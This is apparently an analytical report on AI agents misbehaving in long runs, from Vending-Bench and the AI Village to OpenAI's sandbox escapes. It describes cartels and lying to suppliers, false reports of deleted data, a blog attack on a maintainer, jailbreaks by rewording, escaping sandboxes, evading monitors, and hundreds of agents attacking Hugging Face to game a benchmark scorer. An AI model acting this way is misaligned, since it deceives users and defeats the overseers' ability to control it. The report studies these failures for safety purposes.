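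The change from confusion to dishonesty may also look sharper than it was, because the test changed along with the models. The first version had no dishonest suppliers or rival machines, so even a ruthless model would have had little opportunity to form a cartel. Some models between these two extremes kept track of the business well enough but trusted everyone. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before settling on an order, and the supplier turned out to have gone bankrupt. GPT-5.1 also paid $2.40 a can for soda.

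### How far did the instruction invite this?

The agent's instructions certainly encouraged some of this behavior. They told it to do whatever it took, and said that Andon Labs' fictional company would judge it "solely on your bank account balance". A person given those instructions by an employer might also decide not to pay refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* warns businesses that an agent with a hard target may learn that complaints and ethical boundaries make no difference to the outcome.

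But other models given the same prompt behaved differently. Andon Labs found that GPT-5.5 quoted suppliers' prices truthfully and that GPT-6 Astra never lied. Astra also has the highest score, so dishonesty was not necessary to win.

Successive models from one company have differed almost as much. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and was better aligned overall, but made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive bargaining returned with Claude Fable 5. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

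Opus 5 once recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. It proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, broke 11 truces with competitors, and paid only $8.54 in refunds. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The changes between the two models affected collusion far more than honesty, so a good record on one kind of misconduct is weak evidence about another.

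GPT-6 Sol also shows that good behavior by earlier models in a family does not guarantee good behavior by a later one. It was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

All these comparisons change the model and keep the instruction roughly the same. Running one model with and without the words "whatever it takes" would measure how much the instruction affects the model's behavior.

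### Models that recognise the test

Manthorpe writes that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, which could partly excuse its lying to suppliers. People who never lie at work may bluff at cards, and a model that thinks the suppliers are characters in a game might do the same. The excuse only holds if the model would stop lying when the suppliers were real, but Luna and Mona had misled real job applicants and officials.

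Fable 5.2 went further and recognised the test by name. 新智元 relays Andon Labs' account that the model remembered reading the 2025 paper, in which each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. The paper does use those three values to calculate demand. The model suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since Andon Labs had deliberately put bankruptcies and refund demands into the simulation. Knowing the demand formula evidently did not help it much, as it bargained weakly and missed the wholesale discounts by placing only small orders.

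Suspecting a test can make a model behave better as well as worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, in a small experiment that peralice calls very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

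The same problem appears outside vending-machine simulations. Anthropic's behavioural audits found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, it is hard to use the number of lies a model tells in a simulated shop to predict how many it would tell in a real one. The count will be too high if the model cheats because it thinks the suppliers are imaginary, and too low if it behaves well because it thinks it is being watched.

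## What happened when agents were left running among people and other agents?

Real people, especially those trying to cause trouble, are less predictable than the suppliers in a simulated shop, which do only what its designers allowed for. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues connected six agents to email and a chat service and let twenty AI researchers try to trick them for two weeks. The AI Village, a public project, has kept agents running together since April 2025, with far fewer people trying to trick them.

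### Six agents and twenty testers

Each agent in the February study had an owner, its own virtual machine and an account on the chat service Discord. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used the OpenClaw scaffold with its usual memory files, but the researchers lifted its default restrictions on tools. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite any file in their workspace.

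At the start of the study, the researchers gave the agents the names of people in the lab and told them to email each person a greeting. After that, anyone in the lab could talk to the agents and try to break them.

### A stranger's secret

Natalie Shapira asked Ash, an agent that belonged to her colleague Chris, whether it could keep a secret, and Ash agreed within limits. The secret was a made-up password, which she emailed to Ash. Ash wrote that it would "reply silently via email only", but it posted the reply on a public Discord channel, so everyone there learned that a secret existed.

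Shapira then asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails because its mail setup was incomplete, so it offered partial fixes. When she kept pressing, Ash looked for other tools and said it could reset the whole email account on its machine. She asked for the reset, but Ash kept looking for alternatives before offering it again as a "nuclear" option. She approved, Ash checked with her once more, and after she approved again, it ran the reset.

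Ash claimed the secret was gone, but it had wiped only its own local mail setup. It could no longer use email, and the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where Chris saw it. He responded, "You broke my toy," and reinstalled the mail software by hand.

The next day, Chris asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. Ash posted a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and so told still more readers about the secret. It called the episode "Confirmation that I can and will refuse harmful requests even from authority figures", although it had just carried out a harmful request from somebody with no authority over it.

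Ash hesitated and asked for confirmation, but it asked Shapira, who wanted the email deleted, instead of Chris, whose mail it was about to disable. A confirmation step protects an owner only if the agent asks the owner. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have suggested changing the password instead. The failure required only a missing delete function and a visitor who kept asking, so it didn't depend on the two-week run.

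### A loop of one hour or nine days

In another case, two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. A user had actually been stepping in every few messages and making them write more. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop on purpose.

One researcher asked the agent Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing. Ash waited about three minutes, found them stable and stopped. The researcher then asked it to record the time of each check in the file it was checking, so each check would change the file. Ash gave the job to two background programs that had no instruction to stop, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted waste and confusion, but it left both programs running and offered to build a bigger version.

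In a third attempt, Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code so the two could compare. It resolved the confusion in about six minutes. In the fourth attempt, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's posts with a thought and a follow-up question, starting with how agents coordinate. They designed a coordination protocol, and Flux scheduled a job that would check for messages from Ash indefinitely.

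The two versions of the study give different lengths for this exchange. In the preprint of 23 February, Shapira and colleagues reported that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and that the owner intervened. In the later version, they reported that it lasted about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their own scheduled jobs.

A nine-day loop would be an example of agents that can't stop, but the corrected account describes an hour's conversation that the agents ended themselves, which is closer to the opposite. Even the nine-day version would have used few tokens, since OpenClaw sends more than 60,000 tokens to the model in one heartbeat with the full history attached.

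The background programs are more worrying. In response to a request that took a minute to type, Ash left a program running on the owner's machine with no end date and reported the job as done. An owner who checked only whether the agent was busy would not have noticed the program.

### "The record is gone"

Ash had also published a document about its first week of sending emails, which named six researchers without their permission. One of them, Alex, complained in the public channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name.

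Alex rejected the offer and kept asking for more. Ash removed the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its long-term memory file and daily logs. It refused to show Alex the whole memory file but offered a record of what it had removed. It also offered to delete the entire file, then withdrew that offer as disproportionate. Eventually it agreed to leave the server and began refusing to answer other people.

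Ash had assured Alex that "the record is gone". A second researcher, Adam, then pointed out that Ash had admitted in a private chat to knowing Alex. The names were no longer in the files, but the current session's context still contained the full conversation. Ash explained this accurately, but by then the explanation sounded like an excuse. Ash also announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but then replied whenever somebody new addressed it, because it could not block incoming messages.

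After more than an hour of this, Chris told Ash that the server was Ash's and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it to leave. Ash replied, "Understood. I'll stay."

Alex's demands grew over that hour, so Ash's growing concessions may not have been drift. The assurance was false simply because Ash had cleared only its files. A wrong report harms an owner whether or not the agent meant to mislead. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get his data back.

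An agent's promise about its future behavior can be just as unreliable. Shapira separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira did it. When Doug warned that the request looked like manipulation, Mira announced a "lesson learned" and promised to refuse such requests from then on. The researchers could not find this promise in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have kept it once the conversation left its context.

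### Attacks that failed, and agents that waited

The agents also resisted many attacks. One researcher hid instructions in encoded text and in an image, and typed fake commands for switching off the safety settings. The agent refused more than 14 variations. Ash would not forge the sender's address on an email, however Shapira framed the request. Jarvis had earlier given a visitor whole emails that contained its owner's bank account number, but it refused when the visitor asked it to alter those emails on the server.

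Some of these successes were fragile. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents refused to believe it, then checked by asking Andy on Discord, through one of the accounts the impostor supposedly controlled. The agents were right, but this check would have failed if the warning had been true.

Several people tried and failed to impersonate Chris before one researcher succeeded. That researcher first changed their display name to "Chris" in a channel where Ash was already suspicious, and Ash noticed that the user ID was wrong. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the name and deleted its own memory files when asked. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared "constitution" and then kept adding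 harmful instructions to it. Ash refused roughly half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied.

The agents did little without visitors. They could have used heartbeats and scheduled jobs to pursue a goal on their own, but they very rarely did. Instead, they asked for detailed instructions, even when their owner had told them to act autonomously. Scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February, which might explain some of the inactivity, but the researchers saw no increase in initiative afterwards. Even getting an agent to check email and respond when appropriate took several days, because the agent kept answering emails it had already answered.

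These results have large limits, most of which Shapira and colleagues state themselves. The testers were trying to cause failures, and the study gives no failure rates. In the later version, the researchers also acknowledge that their setup ignored OpenClaw's security advice, under which an agent serves one user and strangers can't reach its chat channels. The cases in which a visitor took control are therefore weaker evidence, since a careful owner would have kept the visitor out. The setup is less of an excuse for Ash's false reports, because an agent can also give its own owner a false report.

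### The AI Village

The AI Village is a better place to look for changes that no attacker caused. The idea came from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, it began with four agents, each with its own computer, in a chat room full of people. They spent their first 30 days raising money for charity and eventually brought in about $2,000. AI Digest, which runs the project, later closed the chat to the public and added agents. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account from 2026, counts 27 agents running eight hours a day.

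The organisers give the agents a new goal every few weeks. After 40 actions, each agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. Kozobarich thinks many errors become permanent during this summarising. After several summaries, the file can still contain a conclusion but not the doubts attached to it, and the agent then treats the conclusion as settled.

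Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that during a competition to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded the misclicks in its memory as software faults, which led it to interpret later misclicks the same way. It became convinced that it was trapped and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Tekofsky writes that the agent needed what may be "history's first AI mental health intervention". Its complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

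The Village ran for two hours each weekday at that stage, so two weeks was only about 20 hours of activity. Still, this is a better candidate for drift than anything in the February study. The agent may have misclicked as often at the start as at the end, but its explanation for the misclicks became more extreme, and its notes preserved that explanation between days.

But only one Gemini 2.5 Pro was running, and Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same pattern. Starting one copy with the old notes and another with an empty memory file would help answer that. The model matters too, since its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, persisted through setbacks without expressing distress. (It did once seem to think that a person was operating its computer and needed coffee.)

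A second change happened during a campaign in which the organisers told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checked whether people were eligible for benefits, and the Claude agents promoted it to charities by email. Kozobarich describes how the charity Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which the agents turned into "social proof" that the tool was useful. They saved this to memory for use in later emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

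*What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a check by the organisers, AI Digest, confirms that Heifer was the only charity that answered and that it said no. Kozobarich mentions one reply, probably automated, while AI Digest counts two, from different representatives to two different agents. Tekofsky adds that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote this tool and a game, most of which contained fabricated claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

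Summaries that drop details could explain how "Heifer replied" lost the fact that the reply was a rejection. They less easily explain why the story kept changing in the tool's favour, since random loss of detail should sometimes weaken a claim. Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception and found 64 cases, about 0.06%, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Agents also made self-serving false claims with no sign of intent in their reasoning, which a search for stated intentions would miss.

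Other agents were poor at catching such errors. OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people for an event, the other agents agreed that it existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Agents can also quickly inflate a plan by encouraging one another. Kozobarich describes a brainstorm in which a simple scavenger hunt grew within five minutes into a worldwide project with buried time capsules and environmental sensors, as the agents called one another's ideas "brilliant". Claudius and Cash had encouraged each other in much the same way overnight.

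People could not always correct a group of agents. During a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs, the group voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real. The agents let the vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

Tekofsky calls the Village an existence proof, so it gives no failure rates either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports some from controlled tests. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options, and each agent knew facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. With most of the models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of 400 attempts, because agents failed to share what only they knew or gave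 way to an apparent consensus. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85%.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's best-known test in that report, based on something the company had seen in real use, gave agents goals that could not all be met. In each run, the researchers started three copies of the same Claude model and told each one to convert the same program, on a shared server, into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

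The agents were following equally legitimate instructions, but every model tested quickly assumed that the others were getting in its way on purpose. The agents began to sabotage one another by stopping each other's programs, locking each other out and disguising what they were doing. Their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those one agent first shut out the others and then let them back in. In many of the successful runs, agents wrote apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

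In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 reached a less reassuring truce, agreeing to compare the performance of their versions and keep the fastest. The copy working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing copies conceded and abandoned what their users had asked for, although no user had agreed to the contest.

The agents assumed early on that others were hostile, so this didn't take a long run, but the escalation did build up over time. In Vending-Bench, the supplier that Haiku accused never gave it cause. Here, an agent that wrongly suspected sabotage would respond with sabotage of its own, which made the others' suspicions correct and gave each agent good evidence for a belief that had started as a mistake.

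With 120 runs per model, these results give a much better estimate of frequency than the Village or the February study can. But every agent in a run was a copy of the same model, and copies tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. A group of different models might be slower to reach the same wrong conclusion, or slower to agree on a truce. It would also be worth repeating the test with one more sentence in the instructions, telling each agent that colleagues might be working on the same server. If most of the fighting disappeared, the main problem would have been that the agents lacked this information.

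### An attack on a volunteer

In the same month as the Agents of Chaos study, an agent targeted Scott Shambaugh, who had never agreed to take part in an experiment. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement for an issue marked as suitable for beginners. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", which Mossdorf, in *WTF*, identifies as the persona of an AI agent. The agent appears to have run on OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the submission around 10 February, citing a requirement that contributions come from people.

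The agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code only because he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". According to The Decoder, the agent had researched his background before publishing. In his own account, which the AI Incident Database summarises, Shambaugh calls the post a personalised hit piece that the agent wrote and published autonomously to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its changes.

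The attack followed directly from the rejection, so nothing in this sequence suggests a gradual change. Programmers routinely have code rejected, and a tester could easily include that, but rejection because the programmer isn't human is much rarer in the text that models learn from. This may therefore have been a tail context, though any coding agent could meet it on its first day.

It is unclear how much of the attack was the agent's doing. Shambaugh at first said the agent's owner was unknown, but a later post of his, also listed in the database, is titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*. So there was an identifiable person behind the agent, but that doesn't settle whether he or she requested the attack, wrote instructions that encouraged a combative reply, or learned of the attack afterwards.

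Willison took the agent's reply as a sign of considerable autonomy, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged AI agent". It points out that a lot of the activity on Moltbook was human activity passing for impressive AI behaviour. A person was also behind the supposed loop that got Flux shut down. The best evidence of who chose to attack Shambaugh would be the agent's standing instructions and a full log of the operator's messages before the post appeared.

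## What did OpenAI find when it used a model built for very long tasks?

On 20 July 2026, in its post on long-horizon models, OpenAI reported on limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had misbehaved on the company's own computers in ways that its existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, made changes, and then allowed limited use again. The company had much better records of this misbehavior, including the model's reasoning, than outsiders had of the attack on Shambaugh, which they had to explain from little more than the agent's public posts.

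### What the existing tests had missed

OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose. About two months earlier, the company had announced it had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A model that keeps going after many failed attempts is well suited to hard open problems.

The same persistence caused trouble elsewhere. OpenAI runs such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what they can reach. Earlier models would stop and go back to the user when they hit one of these limits. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

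OpenAI says evaluations designed for models with shorter runs can miss such behaviour. If a test ends after 20 minutes, or every model so far has stopped by then, the results don't show what a model does in its second hour. The company did not publish the date of the pause, how many people had access, or how many sessions went wrong. Access returned "several weeks" before 20 July, so the pause probably fell in the spring or early summer.

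### An hour spent on a public post

The clearest example comes from an internal evaluation, although OpenAI presents it among the lessons of internal use. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model developed PowerCool, a new schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each training step. PowerCool improved the result significantly.

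OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the sandbox blocked access to outside sites. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and made a public submission, following the contest's instructions instead of OpenAI's.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, and together they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus read the submission, used the method and credited its source. The contest probably benefited, but OpenAI could not undo the disclosure, and it could not have done so if the model had posted customers' data instead.

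The failure required both a conflict between two instructions and a model persistent enough to act on the wrong one. The agent should have followed its owner's instruction, because the people who write a contest's rules can't know that one entrant's owner wants its results kept private. But an agent can't ignore every document it finds, because a project's files often contain instructions for running a program or laying out results. It has to work out which parts of a document it may follow, and here the word "only" should have made the answer clear.

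Earlier models seem to have made the same misjudgement. OpenAI says they gave up on the public submission, which suggests they had also meant to make one. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would have found nothing on GitHub and recorded a success. If the earlier models did misjudge the task, their good record came partly from giving up easily, and a more persistent model with the same judgement would not match it.

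Exposure alone could account for the different outcome, because a model that keeps trying has more chances to get through even if nothing about it changes during the hour. (It probably also learned from its failures, which would make the later attempts better than the early ones.)

OpenAI doesn't explain why the model preferred the contest's instruction. The model may have forgotten the Slack instruction, because OpenAI found its models worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and the results came at the end of the work. But forgetting would explain only where the model posted, since it could still have asked for help when the sandbox kept blocking it throughout the hour. OpenAI could test whether forgetting was the cause by repeating the Slack instruction just before the model reports and checking whether it still posts to GitHub as often.

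### When each step looks acceptable

In a second case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve itself. It wrote that it was working around a security check. OpenAI uses this case to argue that people need to supervise long-running agents differently.

Many existing controls judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. An agent that works for days may take thousands of actions that each pass these checks but together produce something nobody would have approved. Suppose a firm allows an agent to read the payroll file, draw charts, and send charts to an outside designer. The agent could chart everyone's salary and send the chart to the designer, disclosing the whole payroll through three permitted actions. OpenAI therefore wants a monitor to assess what outcome the sequence of actions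 is leading toward, as well as whether each action is allowed.

OpenAI adds that a model working over a long period can learn what an approval system misses. Each refusal gives the model some information about what the system looks for. A person who approves requests one by one may not notice that the fifth is a reworded version of the first. Ash similarly refused a harmful instruction in the February study, then accepted a later wording of it.

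The argument is sound, but OpenAI's own examples only partly illustrate it. The GitHub post broke an explicit instruction in a single step, so a check on single actions could have caught it if the check had included that instruction. In the second case, the model wrote a comment describing what it was doing, and that comment alone would have given a reader good reason to step in. Both cases required a reviewer who could see what the user originally asked for alongside the latest action, even if the two were hours apart. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can do this, but so could a simpler one that is given the instructions again with every action.

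### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into adversarial tests and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in use, which is useful evidence that the tests reflect real behaviour. But the tests are based on known failures, so one based on the GitHub post is likely to catch another unwanted post and much less likely to catch a new kind of misconduct. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

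OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and reports that it stayed aligned for longer. This is better evidence that forgetting matters than Yue's explanation of her deleted emails, because OpenAI changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change. However, OpenAI describes this training as one of several steps it took to make the model less likely to act without permission. Without a comparison in which only the memory training differs, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from that training.

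The new monitor reviews the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can review what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false. Yue had no such control over the agent in her inbox. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect a long session, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

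These controls bring a person back into work that was attractive partly because nobody had to watch it. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has been tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It doesn't report the rate of false alarms, which matters because a user who has dismissed many of them may dismiss the next alarm without reading it.

### What the replay can establish

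To evaluate the monitoring system, OpenAI reran a small set of environments from internal use in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the model's misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

It describes three of the misses. In the first, the model started a second coding session with looser permissions than the job needed. In the second, it noticed that a resource had disappeared, began exploring other live machines without good reason, and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the third, all its commands were hanging, so it issued a command to stop every process it could on that machine. That command timed out and never ran.

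The rating of the third miss is debatable. Even if the command had worked, the damage might have been small on a temporary machine. But it failed by luck, and the model had shown no restraint. Replit's agent had also responded to a puzzling technical problem with a drastic command, and that one apparently worked. Rating severity by what happened will make a model look safer than rating it by what the model tried to do.

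OpenAI didn't publish the catch rates behind "considerably more", or the number of environments, so the increase could be from two catches in ten to five, or from two to nine. It had also designed the safeguards after studying these failures, so the replay tests them on cases their designers already knew. OpenAI acknowledges that a replay doesn't reproduce the original exactly, because the model's outputs vary and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. The company chose the cases, ran them and judged the severity of the misses itself.

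OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access had returned, but that depends on its monitoring having caught any that occurred. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Even if the flaw was unrelated to the monitor described in July, it is a reason not to treat a lack of alerts as proof that agents behaved well.

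### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day the post appeared, OpenAI was also collecting evidence of a much larger failure, an extreme case of agents that would not accept a limit. It happened in an evaluation, with no customer or employee relying on the agents' work, so it provides little evidence about ordinary use.

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into test software. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and counted about 17,600 actions spanning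 four and a half days, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They attribute about 95% of the activity to a "highly-persistent internal model" that OpenAI did not intend for release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model whose users reported deleted files the same month. Their description of the internal model resembles the one in OpenAI's post of 20 July, but that doesn't establish that the two are the same model.

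The agents' main motive was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and finding the answers to their tasks was secondary. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the permitted method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon had a way to produce a passing answer, but they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them, so hundreds of agents attacked a company to learn how it worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts.

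When the attack took off, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in, even though they recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task. That figure can't be applied to agents in general because, as Anderson (2026) points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents ever used the board.

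The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which they list as a limitation, partly because the same model had taken part in the attack. They checked some of its work by hand and found errors.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but the two companies did not attribute it to OpenAI's models until 21 July. The message board stayed in use for almost a week after the attack ended. When OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, the newest entries were from the day before. Anderson says that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for these evaluations. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

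The attack also happened during the "several weeks" in which OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its new safeguards. Both can be true because the safeguards covered internal use and the attack came from an evaluation. But an agent can do as much harm from a test as from a deployment if it can get out of the test environment, and OpenAI had used its trajectory monitor on employees' sessions but not on agents with hacking tasks.

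### Pauses and returns

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work in which they could execute code. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, both because of the attack and because of early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk.

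In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet during training. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI noticed the problem far sooner than it had in July but could not act on the warning quickly, so being able to stop a run is at least as important as being able to review its trajectory.

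OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. News reports give different reasons. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) connects the pause with agents that had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says OpenAI's incident report links it to the escape on 20 September. The dates fit TechSpot's account better. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause began on the day of the escape.

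Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit, which is important because these models are distinguished by their persistence.

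Training resumed with internet access blocked. Software enforces this limit, as it does with Replit's separate databases. But the sandbox in the NanoGPT case was also meant to block outside access, and the model found a way through in an hour. Such a barrier has to withstand every attempt the agent has time to make. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

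The same tension between persistence and obedience contributed to OpenAI's decision, announced on 28 September, to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model reported to users on its work, a weakness that makes long unattended runs harder to check. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

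The debate inside the company continued after the release. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limiting the advance of the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Two days later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) cited an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests and might never be released. Neither company had announced a general halt.

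## Why did the agents' behaviour change over time?

OpenAI attributed its long-running model's behaviour to both persistence and forgetting. These need different remedies, because repeating an instruction may help a model that has forgotten it but won't necessarily stop one that keeps looking for ways round a barrier. Other cases suggest that agents came to believe their own false notes, slipped out of character, or gave in to people who kept asking. An agent may also have stayed the same throughout a run and simply had more chances to fail. These explanations differ on when failures should occur and what should prevent them, and researchers have tested several of them in controlled experiments.

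### The same risk at every step

If exposure is the whole explanation, an agent that has run for a month is no more likely to fail at its next step than a fresh copy in the same situation. Restarting it would not help. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how long a task such an agent can manage. If it gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, the number of steps at which its chance of success has fallen to s is

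H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 steps at 99.9%.

The PocketOS deletion fits this explanation best, since a longer run would only have given the agent more chances to meet the same obstacle.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so the failures could not be explained by the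 number of chances to make a mistake alone.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

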